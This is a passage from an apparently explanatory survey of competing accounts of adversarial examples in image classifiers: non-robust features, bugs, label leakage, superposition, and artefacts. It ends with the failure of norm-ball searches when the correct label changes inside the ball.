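A perturbation made for one model often changes the answers of other models too, even when their designs differ. Non-robust features would explain this, since models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar features. To test this explanation, Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-target photographs, which they had perturbed using the network ResNet-50. The kinds that learned most from these photographs were also the ones that, after normal training, ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. This trend fits the explanation, although it is based on only five kinds of network.

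Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tested the link by looking for perturbations that do not transfer. He trained ten extra networks on the same task. At each step, he changed the photograph to push the attacked network towards the target class and the ten others towards the right answer. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these perturbations and with normal PGD.

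| Norm and perturbation | Fools a freshly trained network | New model's accuracy, right labels | New model's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, PGD | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Maximum, Nakkiran's | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Euclidean, PGD | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Euclidean, Nakkiran's | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network at least 98% of the time but almost never fooled a new one. A model trained on them learned nothing useful about normal photographs. The perturbations are bugs, in the sense that they exploit quirks of one trained network.

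Nakkiran also built a task in which bugs are the only possible explanation. Every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images. It was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its prediction on nearly every test image.

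Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They meant to claim only that fixing every bug would still leave a model vulnerable through its non-robust features, not that adversarial examples can never be bugs. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations support their explanation of transfer, since a new model learns nothing from the ones that don't transfer.

Their reply is less convincing on how heavily models rely on non-robust features when robust ones are also available. They point to their own fixed-target model, which scored 43.7% on the right labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones. Nakkiran's PGD runs used larger perturbations, and under the maximum norm the order reversed, with 23.7% on the right labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. It seems well established that useful non-robust features exist, but how much models rely on them compared with visible features appears to depend on the set-up.

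For someone running a search, it matters how often ordinary PGD returns bugs without anyone asking for them. Crawford and colleagues estimated this by training four more copies of the attacked model from different random starts. If a perturbation also shifts the copies' average answer, it has probably changed something that all of them learned from the data. They measured that shift as a fraction of the usual difference between photographs of the two classes. Counting shifts below a tenth as bugs, they found the following for an ordinary CIFAR-10 model under the maximum norm:

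| Radius | Successful perturbations that were bugs |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

So a search with a very small radius mostly finds bugs, while a search at the usual radius of 8/255 finds almost none. The cut-off of a tenth is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues think there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds, but the trend is the same at the stricter cut-offs they tried.

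Crawford and colleagues also found a check that needs no extra models. Many developers make small random changes to their training photographs by cropping, flipping, rotating or recolouring them. When Crawford and colleagues applied such changes to photographs perturbed by ordinary PGD, 95% kept the target label. Among photographs perturbed by Nakkiran's method, 86% reverted to the correct label.

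### Learning from another model's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the second experiment is about perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the training photographs. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 photographs the first one got wrong, unaltered and with their wrong labels. The new network had never seen a correct label or a perturbed photograph, but it scored 49.7% on the normal test set.

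In a stranger version, Wallace used a network that reads handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the labeled clothing then read 91% of real digits correctly. He concludes that the labels leak information about the model that produced them. On this view, the second experiment copies the first model indirectly, and the perturbations are unnecessary.

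Engstrom and colleagues reply that the copying can't involve the first model's internal weights, because the experiment also works when the new model has a different design. Only the features can pass between the models, and features that were just quirks of the first model would not help the new one classify normal photographs. They suspect that useful features also explain Wallace's results. For example, a half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network that learns this association from the wrong label will classify some real frogs correctly.

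Nakkiran's perturbations are the best evidence for this reply. The new labels on his photographs match the attacked model's answers as closely as the labels on the PGD photographs do. Training on the PGD photographs worked, but a new model trained on his scored below 3%, which suggests that matching the attacked model's answers isn't enough to copy it.

Wallace's result limits what retraining can show. In his experiment the green background is plainly visible, so success at learning from wrong labels does not by itself show that the images contain a hidden pattern. The fixed-target version avoids this problem because the label depends only on the photograph's original class, so a cat is labeled "deer" whether or not anything in the picture resembles a deer.

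### What a non-robust feature could look like

None of these experiments isolates a single non-robust feature for inspection. Goh looked for one in a simpler setting, which he describes in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019). For a linear feature with weights *a*, the dual-norm rule from the previous section gives

worst-case usefulness = usefulness − ε · (dual norm of *a*) / (standard deviation of *a* · *x*)

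Goh applied this to the main directions in which CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs vary. Fine-grained patterns were less robust than coarse ones but also less useful, so no single direction was both fragile and a good predictor. He then found two ways to construct a feature that was both.

One way to construct a useful, non-robust feature is to add up many fragile patterns that each predict the label only slightly. If the patterns are largely independent, their sum can predict the label well and remain fragile. Goh considers this closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The other way is to contaminate a robust, useful feature by adding ten times the brightness of a pixel that hardly ever varies. On normal photographs the new feature behaves almost exactly like the old one, but a small change to that pixel can reverse it. The new feature counts as useful and non-robust, although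 its fragile part does not help predict the label.

This is a flaw in the definition. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because for any robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows contaminated features but argue that their experiment rules them out as the explanation. If those features were the explanation, PGD with fixed targets would change only the useless pixel. The useful part would still indicate a cat while the label was "deer", and the new model would fail on normal photographs. So the experiment supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses. Goh agrees that the experiment separates the two cases, but he considers finding a definition that does so an open problem.

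Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case in which every quantity can be calculated. The two classes are Gaussian clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, as in the two-number example earlier in this section. The best classifier gives the numbers the weights Σ⁻¹μ. When the numbers are independent, as they are in the example, each weight is the number's mean divided by its variance, so the weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40. The point μ scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and lowering the second number by 0.125 brings that to zero.

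Whether 0.125 is a small change depends on how one measures it. In Euclidean distance it is tiny. Measured against the data it is large, since it amounts to 2.5 standard deviations of the second number. Ilyas and colleagues prove that this mismatch between the adversary's metric and the data's is what makes the classifier vulnerable. In their theorem, the adversary may use a perturbation of any size but pays a penalty for size, set by a constant *C*. The extra loss it can cause is

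tr[(*I* + (*C*Σ − *I*)⁻¹)²] − *d*

where *d* is the number of dimensions and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. For independent numbers with variances σᵢ, this equals the sum of (*C*σᵢ/(*C*σᵢ − 1))² − 1. Take two numbers whose variances add up to 4, and let *C* be 2. If both variances are 2, the extra loss is 1.56. If they are 3 and 1 it is 3.44, and if they are 3.4 and 0.6 it is 35.4. For a fixed total, the extra loss is smallest when all the variances are equal, because the data's metric is then just a rescaled version of the Euclidean one. The loss in this theorem measures how poorly the fitted clouds describe the perturbed points, so it isn't an error rate.

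A second theorem describes adversarial training in the same setting. The model still learns the right means, but for perturbations that are not too large it replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + *I*/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where λ falls as the permitted perturbations grow. The formula inflates every variance, which makes little difference to a large one and a great deal to a small one. In the example, λ = 10 corresponds to perturbations with a typical length of about 0.3.

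| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the two numbers | 1 and 40 | 0.84 and 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy under the worst perturbation of length 0.3 | 0.1% | 75% |

After adversarial training, the model barely uses its best predictor. This protects it from the attack but lowers its ordinary accuracy by 12 points. Whether a feature is robust also depends on its units. Recording the second number in units a twentieth of the size would make it a robust feature at the same radius.

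Adversarial training also changes the direction of the model's gradient. With ordinary training, the gradient is 83° away from the line between the two class centres, so a perturbation that follows it looks almost unrelated to the difference between the classes. Adversarial training reduces the angle to 40°. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this reduction for the worst-case choice of μ, and suggest that it explains why perturbations computed on robust models look more meaningful to people.

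### Cues that nobody could have listed

Nobody could have written a hand-picked test like HANS for the patterns in the fixed-target photographs, because people see only mislabelled cats and dogs in them. The patterns were enough for 43.7% accuracy even though everything visible pointed to the wrong class. For testers, this is the strongest result in favour of automated search, because it shows that automated search can find predictive cues that nobody would have suspected.

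The experiments also suggest how to check what a search has found. If a perturbation changes the answers of freshly trained copies, it probably reverses something in the data. To check whether a batch of perturbations carries predictive information, a tester can relabel the perturbed inputs with fixed targets, train a new model on them and test it on normal inputs. That requires access to the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model, which an outside tester may not have.

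A cue that passes these checks predicts the label on new data from the same source, but it may be useless elsewhere. Mouton and colleagues tested their medical models on images altered by blurring, noise, changed contrast and similar corruptions. On tissue slides, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 24.9%, while the robust model's fell from 76.1% to 45.8%. The robust model did better on the corrupted images in four of the five datasets, all except the chest X-rays. Mouton and colleagues attribute the ordinary models' poorer results to their non-robust features. The evidence is indirect, because adversarial training may change a model in other ways, and some of the corruptions resemble the small perturbations it teaches the model to resist.

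A tester who has confirmed such a cue still can't say what it is. Ilyas and colleagues therefore conclude that as long as models depend on non-robust features, no explanation of their answers can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. Others doubt that the patterns are so alien. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, and *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports recognisable features in the perturbations. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) goes further and attributes the success of the relabelling experiment to the shape of the model's decision boundary.

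## Other explanations of the same perturbations

The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is good evidence that a perturbation can reverse a pattern that predicts the label. But they trained all their models on labelled photographs, and the experiment didn't test how a network stores the patterns or whether the patterns belong to the photographed objects. Researchers who studied these questions reached different conclusions about what these perturbations are.

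### Patterns that help only one kind of training

A model can learn to classify by something meaningless. If an attacker adds the same small patch to every training photograph of one class, the model will learn to use the patch to identify that class, but nobody would call the patch a real feature of it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) suspected that non-robust features are similarly meaningless, and proposed that a real feature should be useful however a model is trained.

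The experiments in the previous section all used supervised training, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Li and colleagues added three self-supervised methods, which learn from pictures without labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar internal values to two altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden parts of a picture. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Their test then went as follows:

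1. They used the filtering procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, which gives a random photograph the internal values and the label of another one. With an ordinary supervised model as the filter and changes of at most 0.5 in Euclidean distance, it produced a training set of non-robust features.
2. They built a set of robust features in the same way, using an adversarially trained model and no limit on the size of the change.
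3. They trained networks on each set with each of the four methods. After self-supervised training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal values, using the labels in the set.
4. They measured accuracy on normal photographs and divided it by the accuracy of the same method trained on the original photographs.

The result of step 4 is the feature set's relative usefulness under one method:

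relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the altered set / accuracy after training on the originals

The overall score is the lowest of the four ratios, so one low ratio makes the whole score low. Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
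| CIFAR-10, lowest of the four | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, lowest of the four as reported | 0.672 | 0.134 |

One of the Tiny-ImageNet figures must be wrong, since 0.074 is below the reported minimum of 0.134. The gap between robust and non-robust features is large either way. The ratio also doesn't correct for guessing, which would give at least 0.1 on CIFAR-10, so 0.307 is poor but probably better than guessing.

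The pattern also held in the other direction. When Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a contrastive model, a new contrastive model trained on them reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a supervised model reached only 18.7%. The result was less clear for features from masked image modelling, which gave 22.2% when the new model used the same method and 21.7% when it used contrastive learning. Perturbations also transferred well between three supervised designs but poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same design.

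Even if a perturbation fools freshly trained copies of a model, it could still be exploiting a quirk of supervised training, because the copies all learned by the same method. Testing it on a network trained without labels would help to rule that out.

### Whether a real feature has to work everywhere

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as useful if it correlates with the label. This correlation is a property of the data, regardless of how a model is trained. Li and colleagues instead measure whether a particular training method can learn and use the feature.

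Each altered photograph in their non-robust set still looks like the random photograph it started as, so its visible content is unrelated to its label. Self-supervised training doesn't use the labels, so it does little to make a network record the faint pattern instead of the visible object. The linear classifier then has only the visible object to use, and fails. The robust set is much easier for these methods because its changes had no size limit and could alter what the picture visibly shows. The low scores are therefore good evidence that non-robust features are hard to learn without labels, but much weaker evidence that they are missing from normal photographs.

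The boundary between training methods is also less sharp than the scores suggest. When Li and colleagues attacked a contrastive network through its own training objective, its classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. It fell to 59.8% when they removed the random picture alterations and an extra layer from the attack's objective, and to 33.2% with a simpler objective. They conclude that the distinction between methods is not absolute. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, computed perturbations using only self-supervised models. These perturbations fooled twelve other image classifiers on between 21% and 94% of pictures, depending on the model used and the classifier attacked. Wu, Tan and colleagues allowed larger changes than Li and colleagues had, up to 10 brightness levels out of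 255 instead of 4, which may account for part of the difference.

*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) points out another limit of the work by Li and colleagues, who trained in four ways but scored the results only by classification. A pattern that doesn't help classify an object might still help outline it or judge its distance.

Working across training methods therefore seems better as a sufficient test than as a necessary one. A pattern that helps under very different methods is probably in the pictures, but one that helps only under supervised training may be there too. Someone auditing a supervised classifier should worry about the latter whether or not it is in the pictures, because the classifier uses it, even if a diffusion model would not.

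### Interference between stored features

Another explanation concerns how the network represents concepts internally. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. Many researchers assume that each concept the network represents corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and they call such concepts features. (Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any function of the input.) A space with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another, so if a network stores more than *m* features, some of their directions can't be at right angles. Researchers call this superposition.

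Let feature *i* have strength *a*ᵢ and direction *v*ᵢ, with length 1. The activations are the sum of all the *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ. Reading off feature *j* means projecting the activations, *h*, onto its direction:

*v*ⱼ · *h* = *a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(*v*ⱼ · *v*ᵢ), summing over every *i* other than *j*

The first term is the correct value, and the sum is interference from other features. A normal input contains few features, so most of the *a*ᵢ are zero and the interference stays small. An attacker can change many features slightly, choosing the direction of each change so that the interference adds up.

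Suppose feature *j* overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, roughly the overlap from packing 101 features evenly into 50 dimensions. On a normal input with two of the others present at strength 1, interference shifts the readout by at most 0.2. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.05, changing feature *j* alone can move the readout by 0.05, but changing all of them can move it by 0.05 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.55, of which 0.5 comes from features unrelated to feature *j*.

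Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed a link between superposition and adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples. They hesitated to say how much of real models' vulnerability this explains.

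Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They tested the link in both directions, using similar networks with 100 features and 20 internal units. Making each feature rarer in the data increased superposition, and the networks became more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

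Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct, because nobody knows how to control or exactly measure superposition in such a network. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a small number of features. It rebuilt them more accurately when ResNet18 had been adversarially trained, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but that is a weak reason to rule others out. They also found that photographs perturbed by PGD activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last layer as normal photographs did, which is what we should expect if the attack works by disturbing many features at once.

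Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also explain the relabelling result. On their account, an attack activates interfering combinations of individually useful circuits, so a new model trained on the perturbed photographs still learns something useful. They don't test this, but if they are right, a new model's success on normal photographs would not show that the perturbation contained a simple pattern that predicts the label.

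### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues made the account precise enough to predict individual perturbations. In their artificial task, each input lists evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network has to pass this information through fewer dimensions than there are classes. Adding up the evidence gives the correct class for a perturbed input, so no human has to judge it.

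For an attack that raises class *t* relative to class *s*, the best perturbation δ under the Euclidean norm is proportional to

*W*ᵀ(*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ)

where *W* is the matrix that compresses the input, and *w*ₜ and *w*ₛ are the directions along which the network reads off the two classes. This is the optimum that PGD's perturbations came close to, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 pushes along (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (1, 1)/√2, it is at right angles to that push, and the best perturbation does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 instead has the direction (1, −1)/√2, the best perturbation changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions −1, 1 and −1.41. The evidence for class 3 then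 changes most, though it does not affect whether class 1 or class 2 has more evidence. This change reflects only where the network placed class 3, but a tester might take it as a sign that class 3 and class 1 go together in the data.

None of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the network had as many dimensions as classes, which made overlapping directions unnecessary. When it had two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

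The overlaps may also explain why perturbations transfer. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data. When the evidence for different classes was independent, the networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When every class tended to occur with its neighbours in a ring, the networks arranged their directions in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Transfer may therefore show only that the data led two networks to store features in the same way. The experiment does not fully separate this explanation from the non-robust-features account, because in the ring data the evidence for one class also helps predict which nearby classes are likely to win.

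Image classifiers fit the theory less well. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. With two dimensions in that layer, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Reducing the overlap in that layer did almost nothing to protect the model, so either interference in earlier layers or something else made it vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

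### Whether robust models store fewer features

If interference is what makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should generally reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on a range of real networks. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted the features in use:

effective features = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

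Here *p*ᵢ is feature *i*'s share of the total activity. Ten equally active features give a count of ten, and the count is lower if a few of them dominate.

Adversarial training sometimes lowered the measured number of effective features and sometimes raised it. The number as much as doubled on simple tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten classes. In a version of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity and by dropping them if it doesn't. That might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 had to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but it contradicts the simple claim that more superposition means more vulnerability. Bereska and colleagues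 also warn that their measure depends on the quality of the autoencoder and is not a literal count.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to join the two accounts by asking which features adversarial training removes. He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and called the weak ones non-robust. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity he tried. At the two highest levels, ordinary training dropped none. The design makes this result likely, because the weak features were a thirtieth as strong as the others and the network was trained to minimise squared error, so losing a weak feature adds about 1/900 as much error as losing a strong one. The task also had no classes to predict, so it can't show that the network dropped useful cues. Elimadi acknowledges that his setting is only an approximation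 of classification.

### Artefacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that some patterns are neither real properties of the data nor accidents of the model, the two categories mostly used in the debate so far. He approaches the question through a puzzle about scientific reasoning from the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two predict different colours after *t*. Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition needs to mention a time depends on which words one starts with. If "bleen" means blue before *t* or green after it, a person who grew up with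 "grue" and "bleen" would also have to mention a time to define "green", as grue before *t* and bleen afterwards. He concluded that people favour "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of classification. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped those habits, so the properties that seem natural to people tend to be ones that were worth tracking.

Neural networks don't share that evolutionary history. A non-robust feature may fit all the data and still seem as contrived to a person as "grue". Buckner argues that seeming contrived doesn't prove the feature will fail on new cases, since Quine himself expected mature sciences to outgrow people's natural sense of similarity. Similarly, some birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that most people cannot.

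A pattern that reliably predicts something might still not be part of it. Buckner calls such a pattern an artefact when it comes from the way an instrument processes the world. During a stay in Germany, he had visual migraines only when he cycled through one forest on sunny days, probably because of light flickering through the trees. The shimmering shapes he saw always meant that he was in that forest, but they were not part of it.

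Knowing a pattern's origin can make it usable. In the Doppler effect, for example, a train's horn sounds higher as the train approaches and lower as it leaves. A listener who doesn't know why may conclude that the horn itself changes pitch. Because engineers understand the cause, they can use the same effect in weather radar to measure how fast rain is moving.

Buckner also discusses the Gibbs phenomenon, which appears when someone approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves removes it. Someone can rely on the overshoot to locate the jump, but it is misleading about the jump's height.

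Such an artefact could pass the checks from the previous section. If all copies of a network process photographs the same way, they will all produce the artefact, and a perturbation that reverses it in one may reverse it in the others. The artefact may even help a new model classify normal photographs, just as the migraine would have helped Buckner tell where he was.

Buckner suggests several ways to tell the difference. One is to look for the processing step that produces the pattern. For example, researchers traced the faint checkerboards in early generated images to the way the networks enlarged an image and then corrected it. Another is to intervene, since changing a real cause should change its effect, whereas curing the migraine would not change the forest. Buckner also recommends analysing the same data by several methods and putting more trust in patterns that keep appearing. Li and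 colleagues ran a test of this kind, though for a different purpose. Buckner warns that such a test is hard to design without knowing which choices produce which patterns, because the methods may all share the choice that produces the pattern in question.

Buckner doesn't show that any particular non-robust feature is an artefact, which weakens his proposal. He also admits that whether something counts as an artefact depends on a person's purpose. Lens flares are usually a flaw in a film, but the director of a *Star Trek* film wanted them. So the idea mainly gives testers something to investigate. Superposition is a plausible place to start, because the interference it causes comes from the way a network stores information, and in simple networks a formula predicts the effects of that interference. If superposition explains a perturbation, the tester has found both an artefact and its origin.

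### What a tester can infer from a perturbation

These explanations are compatible, and different perturbations of the same model may have different explanations. The table lists what each explanation implies and what evidence would support it.

| Account | What the perturbation exploits | What a tester may infer | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features (Ilyas and colleagues) | A cue in the data | The pattern predicts the label in new data from the same source, and other models may use it too | Training on relabelled, perturbed inputs with fixed targets helps a new model on normal inputs |
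| Dependence on the training method (Li and colleagues) | A quirk of training | Models trained the same way probably share the weakness, but the pattern may mean little outside that method | The perturbation fools fresh copies of the model but not networks trained by other methods |
| Superposition (Gorton and Lewis; Stevinson and colleagues) | A by-product of storage | The network's features overlap, and the parts of the input that changed may have no bearing on the right answer | The overlaps predict the perturbation, and the attack weakens when the network has more dimensions |
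| Artefacts (Buckner) | An artefact to be traced | The pattern may predict well, but it is unsafe to treat it as a property of the object until someone knows its origin | Changing a processing step removes the pattern, while changing the pattern leaves the object as it was |

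## Why choosing a distance means choosing which features matter

Most of the perturbations in the last two sections came from searches inside a norm ball, so they depended partly on the choice of ball. Testers who search a ball usually assume that every input inside it has the same right answer as the original. If they then use the result to judge which cues the model uses, they also assume that the ball contains every change worth testing. Both assumptions are about the task, and either can be false.

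### When the right answer changes inside the ball

An adversarial example exposes a model that reacts to a change it should ignore. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the opposite failure, which they call an invariance example: an input inside the ball where the correct answer has changed but the model's has not.

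*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, describes a simple case. Suppose a model that reads handwritten digits first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, depending on whether its brightness is above 0.5. Most small changes then have no effect, so the model is very robust under the maximum norm. But a picture that people read as a 4 can become identical to a 1, for instance if the extra strokes have a brightness of only 0.45.

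To see whether published models fail in this way, Tramèr and colleagues altered digits from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits:

1. They took a test digit and looked through training digits of a different class, after slightly rotating, shifting and resizing them, for one that was close to it.
2. They moved each pixel of the test digit towards the other digit, by at most the radius of the ball.
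3. They asked 40 people to label the results, mixed with unaltered digits. They counted the right answer as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

One of the researchers also altered digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same limit.

| Altered digits | People saw a new digit, radius 0.3 | People saw a new digit, radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 21% | 37% |
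| Made by hand | 26% | 88% |

Other researchers had proved that one model would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the automated digits at that radius, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made digits it agreed with them on 12%, about the same as guessing. They disagreed because people had switched to a new digit on 37% of the automated digits and 88% of the hand-made ones, while the model almost never switched. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same.

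Adversarial training made this failure more common. Among the automatically altered digits that people relabelled at radius 0.4, an ordinary model's predictions matched the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five models designed to be robust. Tramèr and colleagues also trained their own models at several radii, and those trained at larger radii matched people's labels less often.

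In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found the same problem at 8/255, the usual radius for small colour photographs, so it isn't just a result of using a radius as large as 0.4, which is more than ten times bigger. Their best CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 73.71% of test photographs under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered photographs that the model had got wrong. The three people labelled about 64% of them correctly.

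The team judged 727 of the photographs invalid, meaning that the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. The attack had apparently turned those photographs into pictures of something else, so the model's answer was reasonable. On the generous assumption that people would label all the other test photographs correctly, their accuracy under this attack would be 90.46%. Excluding the invalid photographs raises the model's score to 79.49%.

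Each rater's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the altered photographs than on the originals, so the low resolution of CIFAR-10 photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide, can't fully explain their errors. The panel was small and possibly biased, since all three raters were from the research team. The researchers also fitted curves to hundreds of training runs, and these curves level off near 90% however large the model or dataset. The two estimates may agree partly by luck, but both suggest that a perfect score in this ball is impossible.

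Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations computed on robust models fooled people more easily than those computed on ordinary ones. Faint noise is enough to fool an ordinary model, so the search rarely has to change what the picture shows. A tester therefore probably doesn't need human judges when searching an ordinary photograph classifier in the standard ball, but does need them for a highly robust one.

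Robustness scores are still far below any such ceiling. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong models trained on the full ImageNet set of photographs. They score between 42.2% and 62.3% under AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) drew on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, which listed 98 CIFAR-10 models for the usual maximum-norm ball, none published after 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

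### Why shrinking the ball is not enough

A smaller radius makes it less likely that the right answer changes inside the ball, but it also excludes harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a change with a Euclidean length of 19. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A model that must give the same answer after every change of that length has to give the goldfinch and the pineapple the same label, but a ball small enough to exclude the pineapple also excludes the noise. Borji (2022) notes in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that rotating a picture slightly hardly changes how it looks to a person but moves it a long way in pixel distance, because many pixels change.

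Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input *x*, all inputs with the same right answer as *x* are closer to it than any input with a different right answer. If this fails for even one input, there is distance-oracle misalignment. Pixel distances are misaligned in this sense.

Let ε* be the distance from an input *x* to the nearest input with a different right answer, and suppose some input with the same right answer as *x* is at least that far away. Then every search radius around *x* has a problem. If the radius is below ε*, the search leaves out the input with the same right answer, so a model can pass the search and still get that input wrong. If the radius is above ε*, the search includes an input with a different right answer, and a model that gets *x* right and never changes its answer within the radius must get that input wrong.

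A better distance might help, but by Lemma 4, constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the original task.

- Suppose someone has an aligned distance. They keep one correctly labelled example of each class and give any new input the label of the closest example. Exactly one of the examples has the same right answer as the new input, and by the definition of alignment it is the closest. So this nearest-neighbour rule is always right, and for handwritten digits it would need only ten examples.
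- Suppose instead that someone has a perfect classifier. They can set the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. That distance is aligned.

Anyone who could build the ideal search space would therefore already have a perfect model to compare with the one under test.

The lemma rules out less than it may seem to, because alignment is a very demanding condition. Every photograph of a cow, from any angle and in any light, must be closer to a given cow photograph than any photograph of a horse is. A tester who only wants a ball in which every input has the same right answer can usually get one by making the ball small, but the search then covers very few of the changes that a model ought to ignore.

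### Why a small ball cannot turn grass into sand

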